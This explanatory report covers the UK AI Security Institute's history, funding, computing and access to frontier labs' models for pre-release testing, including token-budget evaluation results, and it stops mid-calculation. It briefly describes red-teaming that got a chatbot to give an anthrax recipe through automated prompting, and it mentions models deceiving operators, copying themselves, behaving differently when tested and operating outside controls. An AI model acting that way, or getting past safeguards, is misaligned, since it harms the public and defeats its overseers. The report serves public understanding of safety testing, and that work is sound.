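# Budget, computing power and staff expertise in the UK AI Security Institute's standing with frontier AI labs

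## What is the AI Security Institute, and what does it mean to have standing with a lab?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before public release, for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. They also research ways to make AI systems safer, and they brief ministers, security agencies and allied governments. The models come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

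No British law requires labs to give the AI Security Institute access, but they have done so, with interruptions, and it is unclear why. The institute may have earned its access by being good at the work, since by its own account it has £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers and more than a hundred technical staff. But it also has a prime minister's support, a record of international diplomacy, and a government that could one day legislate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, lists Australia, Canada, France, India and Japan among the countries that have formed similar bodies. What they need to copy depends on which of these advantages matter to the labs.

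### From Downing Street to the Cabinet Office

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The executives also agreed in the statement to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. The loosely worded statement included no promise to hand over a model for testing, and it tied the cooperation to better public services as well as safety.

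The government soon renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the US, Singapore and Google DeepMind among those that had agreed to partner with it. According to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), the institute kept the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the science department kept the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector.

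Peter Kyle, the Labour government's science secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the body would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office and, separately, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

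Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute already had close ties to the top of government. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors also write to the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, including the warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times'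 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### A tester without powers

Ministers limited the institute's role in its founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

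Three years later the arrangement was the same. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the state and the company disagree about safety. They added that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

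On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it more mildly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. On either reading, the amendment gave the institute no immediate right to access models. The committee's report, published a month after the amendment was tabled, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps.

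### How the testing works

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The founding paper set out four areas for the institute's early evaluations:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, for example in cybercrime or weapons acquisition;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and other measures that stop harmful use;
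- behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or making copies of itself.

One of the institute's cyber evaluations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, according to The Star, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

A red team attacks a system, with the owner's agreement, to find weaknesses. A reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

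A capability evaluation measures how much help a model could give without its safeguards, and red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to get past them. A lab needs both to decide on a release, because weak safeguards matter little if the model has no dangerous abilities, and a dangerous ability is easier to tolerate if the safeguards take months to break.

Before release, the lab typically gives the institute's staff remote access to a late version of the model. The testers run prepared evaluations, attack the safeguards, and send their findings to the lab, which decides what to change and when to launch. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The lab may keep changing the model during testing, so the version the testers saw can differ from the one customers get. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026),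 told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026.

### What counts as standing

Here, a tester's standing with a lab means what the lab lets it see and do, how early, and whether the lab changes anything because of what the tester finds. Two testers can both have "pre-deployment access" but very different standing. One might get to use the finished product as a customer would, two days before launch, while the other spends a month with an unprotected version and sees the lab rebuild a filter as a result. An outsider can look for five signs of standing.

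| Sign | Weak standing | Strong standing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access at launch or after it | Access well before launch, while the lab can still change the model |
| Depth | The same interface customers use | Versions without safeguards, details of the safeguards, internal information |
| Duration | A few days, once | Several weeks, with a return visit to check repairs |
| Publication | The lab decides what the public learns | The tester publishes its findings, apart from dangerous details |
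| Response | The lab acknowledges the report | The lab fixes the fault or postpones the release |

Each deeper level of access lets testers learn something they could not learn from the level before. Ordinary use through an interface is enough to show what a determined customer could extract, but it is a poor guide to capability because a refusal looks much like an inability to answer. Testing a version without safeguards removes that doubt. Details of the safeguards, such as what a filter looks for, let a red team target its attacks and find in hours what might take an outsider weeks. Internal information about how the lab trained the model and what its own tests found matters most for studying loss of control. The institute studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which is hard to tell from their answers alone.

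Accounts differ on how much access the institute has. The institute claims on its website to have "privileged access to [the labs'] development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if "development approaches" means safety plans and procedures rather than training methods. But the institute gives no example and makes the claim on a page that advertises its strengths, so it is safer to assume that it mostly lacks access to information about training.

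Access before release can still come late, because a lab's staff can use a new model inside the company before anyone outside sees it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted weak controls on this internal use as a separate gap. The length of a test also affects what testers can conclude from it. A safeguard that breaks in six hours is plainly weak, but one that survives a week of attacks may still fail against someone who has a year.

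Outsiders can know only part of how labs work with the institute, because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for its Gemini 3 model. In a second written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested. The public record therefore leans towards access that a lab or a minister was glad to announce, and the absence of an announcement about a model is not evidence that its maker refused access.

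The lab's response is the hardest sign to interpret. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a peer complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic released "the model" regardless. The minister confirmed that the tests came before the launch. A lab that releases a model after a bad finding may have ignored the finding, fixed the fault first, or judged the remaining risk to be small, and only the lab and the institute can know which.

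### Why labs might let the institute in

The simplest explanation is that the institute's staff find faults that the lab's own people miss. If so, the institute's access should widen as it hires and builds better tests, and go deepest in the fields where its specialists know more than the lab's. A private tester of equal quality should get much the same access, and a friendly government with few experts should get little. The comparison with private testers is imperfect, though. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A company could spend as much on staff as the institute does and still lack that knowledge.

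A lab may also care less about the findings than about being able to say that a respected outsider examined its model. "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the New York Times, and labs have reason to show that they are not doing so. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute published its findings six days later and security experts cited them widely. Labs with this motive would probably publicise the testing and favour testers who cannot block a release. They would offer enough access for a credible report, but not so much, or so early, that it put the launch date at risk. They would probably care little whether the testers worked for a state, provided people trusted them.

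Diplomacy is the most plausible explanation for how the relationship began. The three chief executives promised to cooperate after a meeting with a prime minister, before the taskforce had published any research. If access depends on Britain's role as a convener, it should improve around summits and calls between leaders, fade when a prime minister loses interest, and extend to other countries that host such meetings. Business deals such as the 2025 agreement with Anthropic also fit this explanation, since a company that wants a government as a partner has a reason to please it. The coming year will be a fair test, because Britain presides over the G20 in 2027 and Burnham wants an agreement on AI from it. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November 2026, two days before he set out his plans.

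Labs might instead cooperate to avoid legislation. If so, they should be more generous when a law looks likely than when ministers rule it out, and British policy has changed enough to test this. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark, asked about statutory powers for the institute, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By August 2026 Narayan was defending voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same reasoning implies that a body that already has legal powers should get more from labs than the institute does. The obvious comparison is the European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

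The institute's access to models may also depend on the US government. An early agreement between the British and American institutes, which Donelan set out in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, provided for joint testing and shared access to models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. The Cabinet Office then announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that tests of the latest models were under way, following work with developers "and the US Government". If US consent decides whether the institute gets access, that access should stop and start with American policy, at about the same time at all the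 American labs, whatever the quality of the institute's work. The US government's own testers should also get access first.

A veto of this kind can explain why access stops, but not why a lab offered it. The other explanations can all be true at different stages: a prime minister's invitation may have started the relationship, while the testers' skill determines how much a lab shows them now. When a lab first gave access is therefore weak evidence of technical value. The depth of access and the lab's response to findings are better evidence. A lab that wants its faults found has good reason to give testers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and to rebuild a filter because they broke it, while one that wants goodwill or a favourable headline has little need to do either. However, a lab that fears regulation might also do both.

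## How much money does the institute have beside the labs it tests?

If the institute earns its access by testing well, it needs money for staff and computers. It has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million. Anthropic's daily revenue is about twice the institute's yearly budget. But the institute knows much of its funding several years ahead, which can matter as much to a testing organisation as the amount.

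### From £100 million to £66 million a year

The £100 million of 2023 was a starting sum for the Foundation Model Taskforce rather than an annual budget, so the later figure of £66 million a year is not a cut. At that rate, the starting sum would have lasted about 18 months, until around the end of 2024. The institute was still testing models in 2025, so either it spent more slowly in its early years or the government added money.

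The institute received a longer funding commitment in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute was to get £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the development and use of AI in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute until July 2026, also listed £240 million in its annual accounts, as part of its research and development budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2026). This is almost certainly the same money, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

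Spread evenly, £240 million is £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million that the AI Security Institute gave on its website while it was still part of DSIT. The yearly sum may fall over the period, or the £66 million may include money from outside the research budget. Either way, before October 2026 the institute could expect roughly level funding until 2030, and inflation would have reduced its value.

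Ministers have praised the institute warmly, but they committed more money to other programmes in the same budget. The institute's £240 million was about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion for research and development over the four years. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, got £1.2 billion, five times as much as the institute. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, had up to £500 million, about twice the institute's budget.

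### Money promised and money spent

All these figures describe what the government said it would provide. The institute's actual spending is harder to establish. The overview of DSIT's accounts divides the department's £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 by public body and by broad area. It lists £152 million for the invention agency and £11 million for the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. It has no separate entry for the institute, because the institute was a directorate inside the department and its spending is included in a larger total.

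A government department can spend much less than its budget. The National Audit Office (2025) found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less in 2024–25 than it had asked Parliament to approve, a shortfall about eleven times the institute's yearly budget of £66 million. This does not show that the institute underspent, since DSIT also paid for broadband, satellites and most of the country's public research. But the institute's budget alone is not proof that it spent the full amount on its work.

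The institute's running costs are also hard to separate from the grants it gives to others. The UK government announced a £5 million grant programme, the Challenge Fund, for outside researchers working on AI security. Each project could receive up to £200,000, and the fund had enough to pay for 25 projects at that amount. On its website, the institute claims the "ability to mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. That figure probably includes other people's money, because the Alignment Project, one of the institute's research funds, began with about that sum from a group of public and private backers.

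If the institute paid the whole £15 million itself over three years, grants would take about £5 million a year, or less than a tenth of its budget, leaving the rest for its own staff, computing and operations. The share could be higher in a year when several grant programmes pay out together.

### The October 2026 increase

The security spending plan of October 2026 raised the institute's own budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute". Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same £120 million four days later as part of the Budget, so the government announced one increase twice.

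The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although it gave a yearly figure for some other items, such as £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The period makes a great difference to what the institute can do:

- Over the four years of the existing settlement, £120 million would add £30 million a year and bring the average to about £90 million.
- Over the three full financial years left in that settlement, it would add £40 million a year and bring the average for those years to about £100 million.
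- In a single year, it would triple the institute's budget to about £180 million, which would then fall back.

The first two possibilities are more likely, since an organisation with a little over a hundred technical staff would struggle to triple its spending and then shrink again. Either would still mean an increase of half or more.

The Treasury said the extra money would pay for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Developing standards takes up experts' time without necessarily giving them a closer look at any lab's model, so a 50% larger budget may buy less than 50% more testing.

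Funding for other parts of the plan can be mistaken for the institute's money. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted four security programmes, with the institute receiving 29% of the total. The rest went to biosecurity (£165 million), a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure (£70 million) and AI-based cyber defences (£60 million). Koopman also reported separate government funding of £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, a danger the institute also studies.

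### Half a day of Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million increase to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the institute's £66 million budget is about $88 million, which Anthropic took in every eleven and a half hours. If the October money brings the budget to £90 million a year, the equivalent is about 16 hours of revenue.

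Anthropic spent all of its revenue in the quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. The institute's budget for three months is about $22 million, roughly one eight-hundredth of those costs.

A lab's research spending would be a fairer comparison than its total costs, and its safety spending would be fairer still, because a research budget includes the cost of training new models, which a tester does not have to pay. Anthropic's safety spending cannot be worked out from its total costs, but if the company spent an eighth of one per cent of those costs on testing its models for dangerous abilities, it would match the institute's entire budget. The institute has to divide that budget between testing several labs' models and doing its own research.

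In October 2026 OpenAI promised £100 million of computing and model credits to a single British biosecurity project. That is one and a half times the institute's annual budget, although credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value.

None of this shows that the institute has too little money to test well. A lab's revenue depends on how many customers it has and what they pay, while the cost of testing depends on how many models and dangers the testers examine and how much expert time and computing each test takes. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, to $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its models became more capable over that time and so harder to test, but nothing suggests that testing them became twelve times as expensive.

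The institute had tested about 30 models by spring 2026, or about 13 a year since its founding. If the whole £66 million went on testing, that would be about £5 million per model. The real figure must be well below that, because the institute also does research and advises ministers. Even £1 million would pay for a serious examination by a small team, though perhaps not one that covered every kind of danger.

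The labs' greater wealth hurts the institute most where both must buy computing power and the time of a small number of specialists. It also leaves the labs with fewer reasons to let the institute in. A company with Anthropic's income does not need a free test worth a few million pounds, because it could pay its own staff or a private firm to do more. If the institute's testing is valuable to such a company, it must provide something the company cannot easily buy, such as classified knowledge or an outsider's credibility. More money helps the institute's standing only if it produces more of those things.

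### What a secure budget buys

Suppose one testing body gets £66 million in each of the next four years, and another gets £150 million this year with no promise of more. The second can rent a lot of computing power and hire contractors at once. But it will struggle to persuade a researcher to leave a permanent job at a lab, because the new job might vanish in twelve months. It may also spend the money badly in a rush to use it before the year ends.

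The first body can plan experiments that take longer than a budget cycle. To learn how fast a dangerous ability is growing, for example, testers have to run the same test on successive generations of models, with staff who remember how the earlier tests worked. The body can also promise a university several years of funding, or tell a lab that the same team will come back to check a fix. A lab that spends weeks explaining its safeguards to outsiders probably cares whether they will still be there for its next model.

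The institute resembles the first body. Its website advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", and DSIT (2025) published its research allocations for the four years to 2029–30 to give partner organisations "visibility and clarity". Still, the plan does not guarantee the money. The National Audit Office found that DSIT had committed 34% of its allocation for 2025–26 to 2028–29 to contracts it could not cancel. Any savings would have had to come from the rest, and a minister can shrink a research team more easily than break a contract.

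Then the new government abolished the department. When peers asked what would happen to science and technology funding, Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. He sought assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The October increase was reassuring on funding, but HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to another upcoming spending review, which ministers could use to raise or cut the institute's allocation.

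Stable funding also makes money a less likely explanation for the sudden changes in access. When American labs reportedly withheld new models in September 2026, the institute's funding was as secure as it had ever been, and the £120 million came only afterwards. A steady budget helps the institute make good use of access over several years, but it didn't prevent this interruption.

### Money from the labs

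Some of the companies whose models the institute tests also contribute to British government programmes, which could be a problem if the institute came to depend on them. Two notable contributions differ in who controls them and in what the companies provide.

| | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend | Use of AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments |
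| Company support | £5.6 million from OpenAI; unspecified support from Microsoft and Anthropic | £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic |
| Form | Research funding and other support | Computing, model credits, access to models and technical help |
| Who runs it | The institute, with an expert advisory board | An independent non-profit organisation |
| Money for the institute's own testing | None announced | None announced |

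The institute set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even as the systems become more capable. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes grants of up to £1 million for outside researchers, with up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors could also back companies working on the problem. Anthropic was among the first supporters, alongside Canadian and British public bodies and several charities.

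OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The fund then had over £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total. The announcement gave no figure for Microsoft's support.

The institute leads the project, but the grants go to outside researchers. Its scientists advise the grant-holders, which takes up some of the institute's time and extends its influence. The institute may later use the researchers' findings in its own work. There is no indication in either announcement that company money pays for model tests or the salaries of the people who run them, and no information on whether contributing companies have any influence over which projects win. The advisory board includes a research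 scientist from Google DeepMind, academics, and the head of Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation.

The institute still has a conflict of interest, because asking OpenAI for research money gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if none of the money pays for testing. The sum is small, though, and losing it would hurt outside researchers more than the testers. After the pledge, the institute's red team also told a reporter how quickly it had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. One case cannot rule out subtler influence, such as a milder private report, but it is some evidence that the £5.6 million did not stop the institute from publicly disclosing weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

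The AI Biosecurity Lab is much larger and further removed from the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) described an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and a scientific advisory committee. The announcement compared the lab to the institute only in its plan to recruit technical experts and work with considerable autonomy. The two may compete for the same specialists in biology and AI. The lab will look for disease outbreaks and speed up the development of medicines, while the institute will presumably keep testing whether AI models could help someone cause an outbreak.

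OpenAI and Anthropic will support the new lab with resources and services rather than cash grants, as EconoTimes pointed out. This gives the companies more control than a donation would, because credits only work on their own models and they decide who qualifies for "trusted access" to the most capable ones. The lab will therefore depend on their continued cooperation for much of its work. Google DeepMind promised research partnerships, but said only that it would "look to provide" similar access to its models.

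None of the £200 million reaches the institute, but it may affect the institute's position. A government that wants OpenAI and Anthropic to help detect epidemics has more reason to stay on good terms with them, and the companies gain a partner in the same Cabinet Office that now oversees the institute. The government announced the commitments on 24 October 2026, five days after it tabled its amendment on inspecting AI companies. The companies may have hoped the commitments would soften the new powers, but the timing is weak evidence of this because agreements of this size usually take months to negotiate.

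## How much computing power does testing take, and who supplies it?

The institute can buy computing power with its £66 million a year, but the labs control the machines it needs most. The most capable models run only on those machines, so the institute also needs the labs' permission to test them.

When the institute tests a closed model, which its maker does not let others download, the lab supplies the specialised chips that run the model, and the institute needs only ordinary servers to run a simulated environment. The institute's software sends a task over the internet, and the lab's computers work out each reply. If the reply is a command, such as one to scan a network for open connections, the institute's servers carry it out in the simulated environment and send back the result. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

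Anyone can download an open model, so AISI can run one on any machine with enough suitable chips. Nobody can then withdraw the model or watch the tests. But open models are a poor substitute for closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

The institute also trains or alters models for its own research. For example, it has studied whether removing dangerous material from a biological model's training data makes the model safer, and how easily an attacker could corrupt a model by planting material in its training data.

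| Use of computing power | Examples | Where the model runs | Could a public supercomputer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing closed models | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The lab's machines | Only if the lab installed a copy |
| Testing open models | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Any suitable machine | Yes |
| Training or altering models | Filtered training data, planted training data | Any suitable machine | Yes |

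### The £1.5 billion of public computing

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for British AI research. One of them, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, also offers time on another machine, Zenith.

These machines suit open models and training. They cannot run the newest Claude or GPT model unless its maker supplies a copy, and no lab seems to have offered one. A lab has good reason to refuse, because universities, companies and public bodies all share Isambard-AI, and anyone who stole the copy could use the model without paying and strip out its safeguards.

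On its website, the AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the national exascale programme, which is for still larger supercomputers. That sum is about 23 times the institute's annual budget, but it is the value of the whole national programme, and the institute cannot spend it. Priority access is more like a place near the front of a queue, so its value depends on how much demand there is for the computers and how often the institute uses them.

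There seems to be no public figure for how much of Isambard's capacity the institute uses. A planning diagram in *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) listed the institute among the bodies with an allocation or share, but didn't give its size. Awards to other users give some idea of scale. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers research projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The largest award equals about 160 chips running continuously for a year. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists smaller awards of up to 10,000 or 20,000 GPU hours for newcomers and small companies.

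An organisation with priority could presumably get as much computing power as the largest of these projects, but it competes with other parts of government. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that the British start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Unit will get up to 1 million GPU hours. Competition should ease if the government carries out its plan to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold, which DSIT estimates will cost £1 billion.

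The supercomputers therefore matter most for the institute's own research. That research may improve the institute's standing if it produces something the labs want, but the supercomputers don't help the institute get access to unreleased models.

### What larger test budgets revealed

Anyone testing an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, must decide when to stop each attempt. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits the total text the model can read and write during one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in its earlier estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing.

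In March 2026 the institute and Irregular, a security company, published evidence that such limits had become too low. Each ran some of its private cyber tests with much larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed.

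The institute followed this in July with a briefing, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which drew on tests in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe most of the experiments in detail. The cyber tests had two parts:

- Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, tried 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each had five attempts at every exercise and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.
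- Five models tried the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, also five times each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older material with a summary so the model could carry on. It told the model whether it had succeeded, but gave no hints about partial progress.

The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded, and counted that attempt as a failure at any smaller budget. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens, for instance, counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 15 million. Averaging over all the attempts gives a curve of success rate against budget without a separate experiment for each budget.

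On the short exercises, the success rate rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks required more than 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million. No model completed the long network attack with fewer than 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the short exercises at the 50 million limit, so even the results at that limit were a minimum for what the models could do.

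The institute also expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. An official who saw only the lower figure would greatly underestimate how much hacking work the models could do.

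Tests with small token budgets also missed some of the progress from one model to the next, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. Over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

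The institute roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. The institute concluded that testers should report a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single score, and that a low score from a test with a small budget can mislead people who have to decide whether a model is safe to release.

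Outside cybersecurity the effect depended on the subject. Going beyond the usual budget raised scores substantially in mathematics and general expert knowledge but very little in software and medicine, as the averages from McFadyen and colleagues show:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
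| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The briefing gives a larger figure for software, a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Both results can be right, since some testers already allow several million tokens on these tasks and get most of the benefit. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. Extra tokens seem to help most where the model can check its own work, such as by running an attack and seeing whether it works.

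The institute has an interest in this conclusion, since showing that good tests are expensive gives it grounds to ask for more money. But Irregular found the same pattern in its own tests. Brown similarly argued to a machine-learning conference, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single scores obscure trends relevant to safety.

An attempt with the full budget of 50 million tokens cost the institute about $10 on average and always less than $60. Those prices are too low to support the objection that few criminals would pay for that many tokens and that the cheaper test is therefore more realistic.

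### From ten dollars to a whole programme

The bill for an evaluation is the product of four numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

A model makes five attempts at each of 71 exercises, or 355 attempts in total. If every attempt used the full 50 million tokens, the total would be 17.75 billion. At an average token cost of $10 per attempt, testing one model costs about $3,550 (£2,650), and testing all ten would cost about $35,500. Even at $60 per attempt, testing one model would cost $21,300.

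This is only an estimate, because the $10 comes from the March tests, which used some of the tasks and somewhat older models. It also leaves out the simulated networks, failed trial runs and staff. The cyber exercises are one of many sets of tests, and AISI's *Optimal stopping*, published in August 2026, mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens.

If examining a model fully costs 100 times as much as running the 71 exercises, it would cost $355,000. At the institute's past rate of about 13 models a year, the total would be $4.6 million a year, roughly 5% of its budget before the October 2026 increase. The institute can afford that, but a university department or a small charity probably could not. The ability to pay for tokens therefore sets the institute apart from poorer testers, though not from the labs.

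Costs could still rise quickly. In the March tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. The institute gave the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. To reach 50%, the same model would need nearly four more doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt. At the March prices, each attempt would then cost about $130 and all 355 attempts about $47,000, about 13 times the original cost.

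The institute has looked for ways to reduce the computing power its tests use. *Optimal stopping* introduces a free program called optstop, which tracks the uncertainty in a model's score as results come in. It stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stabilised. It requires more evidence when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success at a dangerous task may be what the testers are looking for. In trials on public tests, it cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without noticeably changing the scores. It would probably cut fewer runs in the cyber exercises, where the institute makes only five attempts per task, but each of those attempts uses a lot of computing power.

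Time can limit testing more than money does. In a long attempt, the model works through thousands of steps in order, which takes time however much the testers spend. Testers can run many attempts at once, but only as many as the lab's machines will accept. With a week before launch and a tight usage limit, they may have to choose between trying many tasks briefly and trying a few properly.

### AI help for the institute's own staff

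Testers also use AI models as assistants to write code, build tests and read through results. If they used them as much as the labs' own researchers now do, the assistants would cost far more than the tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, the prices an ordinary customer pays. If the institute's 100 technical staff used as much on 220 working days a year, the cost would be:

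100 people × 220 days × $2,400 = $52.8 million

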